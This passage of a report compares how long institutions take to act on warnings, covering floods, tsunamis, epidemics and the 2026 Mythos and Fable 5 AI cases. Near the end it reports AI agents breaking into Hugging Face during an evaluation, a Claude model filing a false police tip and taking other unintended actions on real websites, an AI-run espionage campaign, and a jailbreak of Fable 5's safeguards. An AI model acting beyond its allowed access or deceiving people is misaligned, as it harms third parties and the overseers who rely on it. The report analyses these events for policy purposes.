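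The later stages are harder to time. About 86% of the Butte County households said they had received a warning, and slightly over half said it came before 4:21 pm, when the official message went out. Some probably counted earlier news reports, or the sheriff's bulletins of 9 and 11 February, as the first warning. Others may have misremembered, since the questionnaires went out eight months later. Only about 17% of the households contacted replied. Among people who could name both the channel and the source, 37% first heard informally, 34% through newer technology such as text messages and recorded calls, and 29% through older channels such as television and loudspeakers. Social media accounted for only about 3% of first warnings.

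Most people did something else before leaving, such as packing or finding their families. In Butte County, 67% of households evacuated, or 83% excluding those who stayed because they thought they were outside the danger area. Evacuation there took a median of 1.5 hours and a mean of 2.2 hours, ranging from 10 minutes to 30 hours.

The response was probably too slow, but the spillway held, so nobody found out for certain. At 2:00 pm, the geologists estimated that the erosion would reach the spillway at about 4:00 pm, which was before the first public message. The estimate given at the meeting was between about 4:30 and 4:50 pm, which would have left 10 to 30 minutes after the message, plus the time the water took to reach the town. Many households needed longer than that, although most of them were driving to the homes of friends or relatives and may have left the flood zone well before they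 arrived.

### The same parts in an AI case

Mythos Preview went through the same stages with different people in charge of them.

| Part | Who does it | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anthropic's testers, and outside testers once they have access | Mostly technology: better and more frequent tests |
| Handover | Anthropic's staff, who tell management, partners and US officials | Organisation |
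| Issuance | Anthropic's management, and cyber-defence agencies for their own advice | Organisation |
| Dissemination | Anthropic, its partners and the agencies, who contact maintainers and operators | Technology, once someone has a list of whom to contact |
| Initiation | Maintainers, banks, hospitals and power companies, who assign staff to the work | Mostly organisation |
| Implementation | Engineers, who write, test and install patches | Both |

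The lag in responding to Mythos Preview differed between recipients, so a single figure would hide the variation. Anthropic's launch partners knew of the model before the public announcement, so their dissemination delay was much shorter than that of a hospital that first heard about it in the news. The hazard arrives when attackers get a model with similar skills, and Anthropic gave no date for that. Its arrival time is therefore much less certain than at Oroville, where geologists could measure the erosion in feet per hour.

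Technology does little to speed up the handover or the decision to warn. Mileti and Sorensen's checklist for helping emergency managers decide faster has 18 items, and only about three concern equipment, such as backup communications and a way to warn people during a power cut. The rest include written plans, agreed triggers, legal authority, practice, a stand-in for an absent official, and involving as few people as possible in the decision. An AI company could adopt nearly all of them without new technology. The managers on top of the Oroville Dam did not know who had the power to declare an emergency, and an AI company with the same problem could not fix it with a better capability test.

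Technology can help more with dissemination and implementation. Automated messages can reach thousands of software operators at once, AI models can help write patches, and automatic updates can install them. But the gains depend on people being ready to use the tools, as Yuba County's failed message system shows. Human reviewers also still had to check Mythos Preview's most serious findings.

With software, the last three parts also happen twice. First the maintainer has to receive the report, start work and write the patch. Then every organisation that runs the software has to receive the patch, decide when to install it and install it. This second round, which an evacuation doesn't have, can easily take longer than the first because it involves far more organisations.

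## Recorded delays in tsunami, flood and epidemic warnings

Institutions have taken between a couple of minutes and several months to warn of a hazard after someone detected it. Japan's weather agency warned of a tsunami three minutes after the earthquake of March 2011. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency in August 2014, four and a half months after a laboratory had confirmed the virus. In most of the disasters below, the longest delay came after detection, while officials decided what to do or had no way to reach the people in danger.

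### Tsunamis in 2004, 2010 and 2011

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 off Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Fifteen minutes after the earthquake, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sent a bulletin to Pacific countries, correctly telling them that they were in no danger. The center had no live sea-level gauges in the Indian Ocean and no list of officials to call there. More than three hours after the earthquake, its staff learned from news reports that a destructive tsunami had struck.

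The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami reached Aceh in northern Sumatra in about 20 minutes, so even a perfect warning would have left little time there. It took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and Thailand and about seven to reach Somalia. On those coasts the failure was in passing on the warning, since a phone call to the right official could have given people an hour or more to evacuate.

Governments then built the warning system that the Indian Ocean had lacked, with UNESCO's oceanographic commission coordinating it. Australia, India and Indonesia have issued its regional alerts since 2011. After a magnitude 8.6 earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012, the three countries issued their first bulletins within about ten minutes. But the system relies on detecting earthquakes. When part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea in December 2018, nobody received a warning, and the waves killed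 more than 400 people in Indonesia.

Chile had a working channel for tsunami warnings in February 2010, but officials withdrew the warning too soon. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck at 3:34 am, and the navy's oceanographic service issued a tsunami warning within about 20 minutes. It cancelled the warning shortly before 5 am, and officials told the public there was no tsunami. Large waves kept hitting towns such as Talcahuano after the cancellation. The tsunami killed more than 150 people, including some who had fled uphill and then gone home. Chile's first warning was fast, so time to first warning is not enough by itself to judge a system.

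Chile later set up round-the-clock earthquake monitoring and changed its rules so that coastal towns evacuate without waiting for confirmation. When a magnitude 8.3 earthquake struck in September 2015, the warning went out in about ten minutes, roughly a million people evacuated, and 15 people died.

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning three minutes after the 2011 earthquake, but its forecasts of 6 metres for Miyagi and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima were too low. It raised them to 10 and 6 metres respectively 28 minutes after the earthquake, just before large waves began to reach Iwate. Many people never heard the correction because the power was out. Some had stayed where they were because a 3-metre wave would not have topped their sea wall. The disaster left more than 18,000 people dead or missing.

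The first magnitude estimates were 8.0 instead of 9.1 for the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, and 7.9 instead of 9.0 for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so both estimates understated the energy released by a factor of about 45. The largest earthquakes take minutes to finish rupturing the fault, and the quick methods rely on rapid shaking that hardly gets stronger near the top of the scale. Fast estimates are therefore least reliable for the largest earthquakes, and they were too low again for the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025.

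The Japan Meteorological Agency still issues its first tsunami warnings quickly, but it has changed their wording. Since 2013, if an earthquake may exceed magnitude 8, the first warning describes the expected waves as "huge" and gives no height. The agency also added sensors on the sea floor. After the Noto earthquake on 1 January 2024, it issued a tsunami warning in about two minutes and raised it to the highest level ten minutes later.

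### Valencia, October 2024

The flood in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024 is one of the best-documented cases of officials having a warning and not passing it on. It killed 234 people, according to RTVE's *La jueza eleva a 234 la cifra oficial de víctimas mortales* (2026). The cause was a "dana", a pool of high-altitude cold air that separates from the main airflow and can bring torrential rain.

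Spain's state weather agency, AEMET, first mentioned a possible dana nine days ahead, and four days ahead it identified 29 October as the most likely day for severe storms, according to its own chronology, *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024). The times below also draw on the environment ministry's chronology (MITECO, 2024), a newspaper reconstruction from the judicial inquiry, ARA's *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025), and an analysis of the court file by García Jaén, Núñez and colleagues, *229 víctimas esperan justicia* (2025).

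| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36 | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest level, for the province's southern coast |
| 09:41 | AEMET extends the red warning to the northern coast and northern interior |
| 12:07 | The river authority emails the regional government that the Poyo ravine is carrying 264 cubic metres a second and rising |
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee starts work; about ten people are already dead |
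| 17:10 | A caller tells the emergency line that relatives are drowning in Chiva |
| 18:36 | The committee decides to send a phone alert |
| 18:43 | The river authority emails about the flood in the Poyo ravine |
| 20:11 | The phone alert goes out |
| 20:57 | A second alert tells people to stay at home and on high ground |

The phone alert came 12 hours and 35 minutes after the first red warning. About three-quarters of that time passed before the committee started work. The committee then took 96 minutes to decide on an alert and 95 minutes to send it. At Oroville, Butte County took 31 minutes to send its alert after deciding on one, without any pre-written messages.

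The forecast was too low, which partly excuses the officials. AEMET's red warnings were for 180 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, and the gauge at Turís recorded 720. The red warning for the northern coast was due to end at 18:00, until AEMET extended it at 17:49. The readings from the ravine fell during the early afternoon before the water surged, so officials could have thought the noon email reported a passing peak. Even so, a red warning and flooded towns by midday were enough reason to convene the committee.

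ARA attributes much of the later delay to attention and authority. The committee was preoccupied with a reservoir that might burst on another river. Firefighters who had been watching the ravines left at 14:30. The emergency line received 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00, with fewer than half of the planned staff at work. Technicians did not tell senior officials about the ravine because they were "not authorized to interrupt" the meeting. The judge, however, concluded that the regional government "knew perfectly well" that the ravine had overflowed, according to ARA's *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government "knew perfectly well"* (2025). The technicians' account implies that the warning was not passed on, whereas the judge's conclusion implies that officials had the information and were slow to act.

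Who delayed the alert is also disputed. A senior emergency official testified that he proposed it at 17:15 and again at 17:38 (ARA, *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas*, 2025). Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, denies that her requests caused the delay. The judge has called the alert "notably late" and wrong in its content (La Marea, 2025). The alert advised people not to travel, but many victims died at home or in garages.

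RTVE reports that the judge thinks the alert could have gone out three hours earlier, just after the committee first met. About ten people had died by then, so most of the deaths came later, though nobody can say how many people would have acted on the alert. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that the judge also sees "clear signs" that Pradas and her deputy could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre. There is no verdict yet, and the investigation will run until at least April 2027, according to *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA* (Barrionuevo, 2026).

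The region may not have fixed the problem. During a storm in September 2026, the regional government sent its phone alert at 22:08, when streets were already under water (Plá, 2026, *Un diluvio histórico desata de nuevo el pánico en los municipios afectados*). A victims' association said the alert had "arrived late again" and that the authorities should have suspended work that afternoon (Giménez, 2026, *Las víctimas de la dana denuncian que el Es-Alert por la tromba*).

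### Central Texas, July 2025

More than 130 people died in the Texas floods of July 2025, even though a phone alert went out before the water arrived. The US National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July. At 1:14 am on 4 July it issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County, which automatically triggered mobile phone alerts. Water entered cabins at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River, probably between 3 and 4 am, and 27 campers and counsellors died. The Weather Service declared a flash flood emergency, its most urgent message, at 4:03 am.

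About two hours passed between the phone alert and the water reaching the cabins, enough time to walk uphill. But it was the middle of the night on a holiday weekend, mobile reception along the river was patchy, and people in the area often received flood warnings, so somebody local had to wake them. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked dispatchers to send a message through the county's own alert system, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received the message about an hour later. The county's emergency coordinator told state legislators that he had been ill and was asleep until about 5:30 am.

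For *Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents*, Bernfeld (2020) interviewed 15 American emergency managers about what delays or prevents an alert in a fast-moving emergency. Their answers included approvals up the chain of command, undefined thresholds, absent managers, nights and weekends, and having to wake up. He found most of the managers through personal contacts, so their answers don't show how common each problem is. He also cites a government audit of four places where only 9% to 17% of residents had signed up for local alert systems, so a faster message from such a system may still miss most people.

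Texas passed laws in September 2025 that require sirens in flood-prone parts of the affected counties and keep camp cabins out of floodplains. Sirens can wake people whose phones are off or out of range, but someone has to decide to sound them unless a river gauge triggers them automatically. Moving the cabins removes the need to warn the people in them.

### The health rules and their missing deadline

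Epidemics are the only hazard of the three with international reporting deadlines. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, a national government must assess a report of an urgent health event within 48 hours. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always notify WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks about it, the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

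The Regulations set no deadline for WHO itself. Its Director-General declares a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. Amendments in force since September 2025 add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. They do not change the 48-hour and 24-hour limits or set a time limit for declarations. The United States rejected the amendments.

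The time to a declaration has varied widely:

- **H1N1 influenza, 2009.** People in Mexico were falling ill by March. An American laboratory identified the new virus on 15 April, and WHO declared an emergency ten days later.
- **Ebola, 2014.** The first patients in Guinea fell ill in December 2013, and a laboratory confirmed Ebola in March 2014. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August.
- **Zika, 2016.** Brazil confirmed that the virus was spreading in May 2015 and declared a national emergency over birth defects in November. WHO declared an international one on 1 February 2016, nine months after the confirmation but less than three after Brazil's declaration.

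Hoffman and Silverberg (2018) compared these three emergencies in *Delays in global disease outbreak responses*. They accept that some delay is necessary, but think weak surveillance and slow efforts to mobilise action have lengthened recent delays. York University, where Hoffman works, blames politics more than surveillance in its summary of the paper. The Ebola dates support that, since detection took about three months and the declaration another four and a half. For H1N1, though, detection took longer than the declaration. Three outbreaks are too few to settle which matters more, and Hoffman and Silverberg offer seven hypotheses for others to test about what lengthens delays.

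One plausible explanation for the slow Ebola declaration is WHO's earlier overreaction to H1N1. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* judges that the outbreak met the legal criteria for an emergency in March 2014, and links WHO's hesitation to a shift toward a more passive role, which the overreaction accelerated. The declaration is an imperfect measure of the response, because medical charities were treating Ebola patients months earlier, but it is the main signal for other governments to send money and staff.

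### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, public health researchers proposed a simpler standard, the 7-1-7 target. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early actions within seven days of notification. These actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, and starting protective measures in the community. In the terms used for other hazards, the first 7 is the detection delay, the 1 is the handover, and the last 7 covers issuance, dissemination and initiation together.

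*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) assessed 41 health events against that target. The events occurred between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Only 11 (27%) met all three parts of the target.

| Type of event | Events | Median days to detect | Median days to notify | Median days to complete early response | Met the whole target |
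|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable | 10 | 16 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Respiratory | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Food- or waterborne | 5 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Carried by insects or ticks | 5 | 38 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The slowest stage depends on the disease. Diseases carried by insects or ticks took more than five weeks to detect but then got a quick response, whereas food poisoning was detected within a day but countries took more than two weeks to respond. Countries did best with haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa, which officials fear and prepare for, and badly with familiar diseases such as measles.

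Responders began at least one of the seven actions within a day of notification in 80% of events, but they completed all seven within a week in only 49% of events. Measuring only the time to the first action would have made these systems look much faster than they were.

Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had delayed them. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of 41 detection problems). The most common obstacle to notification was that whoever found the outbreak did not tell the right authority (7 of 32), and the most common obstacle to response was a lack of money or other resources that could be released quickly (9 of 56). Nigeria found a fairly cheap remedy for this last problem. It set up a fund for early outbreak investigation, and the median time to respond fell from six days to two.

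Detection can also improve quickly. In WHO's African region, the time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, according to Prevent Epidemics, a public health initiative. The response now seems to be the harder part, at least in Liberia. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers 134 events there between January 2024 and June 2025. Officials reported at least one obstacle to the early response in 82% of them, compared with 57% for detection and 15% for notification. These percentages don't measure the length of delays, and the response includes seven separate tasks that can go wrong.

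According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand, WHO included the 7-1-7 target in the programme of work it published in 2025, and the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, uses the target in measuring results.

### Where the longest delays fall

| Case | Main delay or failure | Length |
|---|---|---|
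| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Dissemination | No official warning on most coasts, including some that the waves took two to seven hours to reach |
| Chile tsunami, 2010 | Issuance, reversed in error | Warning within about 20 minutes, cancelled about an hour later |
| Japan tsunami, 2011 | Detecting the true size | 3 minutes to the first warning, 28 to the first correction |
| Valencia flood, 2024 | Issuance | 11 hours from the first red warning to the decision, then 95 minutes to send the alert |
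| Texas flood, 2025 | Local issuance and initiation | Over 3 hours from the phone alert to the firefighter's request for a county message |
| H1N1, 2009 | Detection | About a month or more, then 10 days to the declaration |
| Ebola, 2014 | Issuance | Four and a half months after laboratory confirmation |
| Zika, 2016 | Issuance | Nine months or under three, depending on the starting point |
| 41 health events, 2018–2022 | Early response | Median of 8 days, against 6 for detection |

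Every row except the last is in the table because many people died or the event caused worldwide alarm, which makes institutions look slower than they usually are. Suppose officials respond slowly in 20 of 100 floods, and disaster follows half of the slow responses and a tenth of the prompt ones. There would be 10 disasters after slow responses and 8 after prompt ones. A study of only these 18 disasters would find slow responses in 56% of them, although officials were slow in only 20% of the floods. Officials can respond much faster in ordinary emergencies than they did in Valencia. In about half of the American chemical emergencies that Rogers and colleagues timed, officials decided within 20 minutes.

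Investigators also know how each disaster ended, so they notice a noon email about a ravine that may not have stood out among hundreds of other messages at the time. A fair test would count the similar emails that no disaster followed. The disasters are therefore better evidence of where a warning can get stuck than of how often it does.

The 7-1-7 studies are less prone to this bias because they include outbreaks that never made international news. They still have some of it, since the five countries chose which events to review and officials assessed their own performance. The record is also biased in the other direction, because some of the longest delays probably occurred where nobody recorded them. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* reports that fewer than half of developing countries have a warning system covering several hazards.

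## How long companies and governments have taken to act on AI capabilities

In the best-documented AI case so far, people found the danger within days, but some defenders were still waiting months later for access they had requested to the model. A tester at Anthropic saw how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack almost as soon as he could use it. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. The Federal Reserve was still asking for access 99 days after the announcement.

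Anthropic has since built other models with similar names. Mythos Preview is the April 2026 model, which only selected organisations could use. Mythos 5 is an updated version, also restricted. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June. That month, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### Mythos Preview from February to July

| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since staff got access |
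|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| Late February | A tester discovers its hacking ability | 4 or fewer |
| 29 March | A news report reveals that Anthropic is privately warning officials | 33 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, and officials warn bank chiefs | 42 |
| 21 April | CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, still has no access | 56 |
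| 7–8 May | Technology chiefs of federal agencies get a briefing | 72–73 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on testing frontier models | 98 |
| 10 June | Agencies still lack White House directions on using Mythos | 106 |
| 15 July | The Federal Reserve is still seeking access | 141 |

Anthropic was worried before the first of these dates. It reports that early signs of very strong general abilities during training led it, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour review before most staff could use a model. The review checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

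According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which summarises a Bloomberg feature, Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, tried the model in February and was staggered by what it could do. Staff had got access on 24 February, when the month had only four days left, so detecting the hacking ability probably took four days at most.

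Anthropic announced the model more than five weeks later. Its launch partners were already searching their software for flaws during part of that time. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reports that the announcement included up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

### When the government first heard

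It is not known when Anthropic first told the US government about Mythos Preview. On 29 March, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that the warning had come "at least a month ago", which would put it at 10 March or earlier. But Fortune credited Axios, and the 29 March Axios report does not say when the warnings began.

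Anthropic's statement narrows the range only slightly. A spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* said that the company briefed senior officials "prior to any external release". If "external release" includes the partners' early access, which began several weeks before the announcement, officials probably knew by mid-March. If it means the announcement, they may have heard only in late March. Anthropic therefore informed officials between 0 and 33 days after staff got access.

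The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), a Reuters story based on CNBC's reporting, describes a call around the end of March, a week before Anthropic released Mythos. On the call, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies how to respond to cyberattacks.

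On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the bank chiefs at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) says the meeting was meant to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, which made it easier to gather them. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*, but his bank was one of the launch partners and already had the model.

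### Why federal agencies waited for access

Anthropic spoke to CISA staff and other officials before the limited release of Mythos, according to a company official quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. But two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA could not use the model, even though some other agencies could. An agency needs a tool, not just a briefing, to find its own weak points before an attacker does.

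One reason was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, and the company was suing to overturn the label. In March a court blocked a wider ban on government use. Agencies then asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) describes an email in which the office replied that it was looking into the matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went to the White House on 17 April to discuss access.

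Progress after that was slow. Anthropic briefed agencies' technology chiefs on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). House Homeland Security Committee staff had their briefing by 28 April, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) calls one of the first for lawmakers, but committee members had to wait until mid-May. On 10 June, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

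Other governments had no such dispute with the company. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk in a speech eight days after the announcement. By then, or within days, the Bank was convening an emergency briefing for the heads of Britain's eight largest banks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* said that America's closest allies might get the model before the US government did.

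The Federal Reserve's wait is the longest recorded. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other new models for the Federal Reserve and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Federal Reserve has gained access since, so the wait was at least 99 days from the announcement.

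Those 99 days measure access to one tool, not how long the Federal Reserve went unprotected. CNBC thought it unclear whether the repair work could start without Mythos. But other models can find flaws too, and more than 100 security specialists wrote in June that the Mythos models are "not uniquely good at these tasks". *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, quotes their letter. It also reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". One part of the government had therefore tested classified systems with Mythos while others were waiting for permission to use it.

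### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 came 56 days after the announcement. It sets up a framework, voluntary for developers, in which the government can examine the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before public release.

Officials spent some of those eight weeks disagreeing. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account in which officials held urgent calls around the clock for days after the Mythos announcement. They drafted an order requiring extended government review of AI models. In May the investor David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March, persuaded Trump to drop it at the last minute. That angered Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who later pushed Trump to sign a scaled-back version.

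At a Senate hearing on 3 June, Bessent disputed that the order had been scaled back and said it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop. Whether or not he is right, Sacks intervened in May, so his intervention can explain only about a month of the delay. The other weeks were spent deciding whether to have an order and drafting it.

### The directive of 12 June

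Ten days after the executive order, the government made the fastest decision of the Mythos affair. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how it came about. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model, found a jailbreak (a way around its safeguards) and promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US export rules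 can treat giving a foreigner access as an export even inside the country, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) dates the shutdown to the same day.

The government took longer to reverse the decision than to make it. On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after they had been in place for 18 days, and both models were available again on 1 July.

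| Part of the lag | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Probably 4 days or less after staff got access | 2 days or less after release |
| Handover to officials | 33 days or less after staff got access | 2 days or less after release |
| First official action | 9 to 42 days from the handover to the warning to banks | 1 day from the handover to the directive |
| Protective action | At least 99 days from the announcement without access for the Federal Reserve | Same day |

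The jailbreak was a simpler problem than the one Mythos Preview had raised. One company can switch off a model within a few hours, whereas finding and repairing flaws in the world's software takes thousands of organisations. The government also had a legal power it could use at once.

Luck also helped. Jassy told officials only because he happened to have a call with them that day. Amazon had initially told only Anthropic, so the White House would probably have heard later if the call had been a week later. Similarly, the sheriff at Oroville learned of the danger because he had stopped to thank the staff.

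### Was the directive too hasty?

The government said it was responding to the risk of a jailbreak. The case for moving fast rests on what officials knew on 11 June. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for the public. It had then released one, Fable 5, with safeguards, and outsiders had got round them within two days. Anyone could use Fable 5, so an attacker might find the same jailbreak while officials conferred. The new review process could hardly have caught the problem, because the order creating it was only a week old when Fable 5 came out.

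Anthropic objected that the concern did not justify the government's steps. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, reports that the company considered the risk minimal. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials had given no sign before the demand that they saw Fable 5 as a threat. The government may also have underrated the harm to defenders, who used the models too. In their letter, the security specialists said it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing.

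In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2026), policy researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, accept that some government review of models will probably be necessary. But they object that the June process had unknown standards and contested legal authority, and that passing it might depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety. They also expect improvised decisions to follow whatever officials happen to hear about, which rewards developers who keep quiet. A company that discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model might then hesitate to tell the government. If so, the quick decision in June could make the next handover slower.

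A short pause for Fable 5 is easier to defend than the rest of the directive. Officials had a specific report from a credible source about a model that was already public, and they could undo a pause. But 90 minutes was probably too little time to fix and test a safeguard, so the choice they gave Anthropic was close to an order to withdraw the model. The jailbreak is also a weak reason for cutting off Mythos 5, since Anthropic already restricted who could use it. The users who had access lost a defensive tool for two weeks or more.

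### Incidents that developers found late

The skilled tester who examined Mythos Preview was looking for exactly the ability he found. Detection can take much longer when an AI system does something nobody is watching for.

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about 30 organisations around the world using Anthropic's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. According to Axios, the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, investigated, banned accounts and notified victims. Anthropic was right to notify victims first, but it did not warn the public, including other possible targets, until 13 November, about two months after detection.

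In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an independent investigation in August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, between 108 and 138 days after the break-in, depending on the day in July. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These dates show how long outside scrutiny took. Judging OpenAI's own response would require knowing when its staff noticed the break-in and when they told Hugging Face. The White House reacted sooner than the courts, since Raw Story says the incident deepened officials' fears about models operating outside human control.

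The other incident that July did little damage but went unnoticed for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police received it as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to discover and report it. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), between 70 and 100 days after the tip. By then it had found other unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

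The two-month delay in detecting the tip may be the most worrying of these delays, even though the tip was the least harmful event. Anthropic was running the model in its own evaluations and could have checked its actions at any time. This suggests that records of what a model did give little warning until someone reads them.

### Why the response to a cryptography discovery was fast

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points and is designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some of these problems, and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems.

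A panel of cryptographers had already assessed Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography when the papers came out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards for lattice cryptography. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue their move to quantum-resistant encryption. On 3 December, three days after the papers came out, NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in both standards.

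NIST wrote the standards, so it was clear which agency should respond. With Mythos, officials spent months working that out. Cryptographers had also spent years attacking these systems, and they could start from proofs that a computer had already checked. Governments and companies were already replacing older encryption, and NIST had chosen backup methods based on different mathematics in case lattices failed. The panel could therefore tell people to continue with their existing plan.

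The three-day figure slightly understates the delay, which began when the model found the attack. The panel published its verdict with the papers, so it must have read them beforehand. The agency also had good news to report. It can quickly confirm that its standards still hold, but replacing a broken standard in millions of devices would take years. The case is strong evidence that preparation shortens the time needed to reach a decision and issue a warning, but much weaker evidence about the time needed for repairs.

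### How long legislatures have taken

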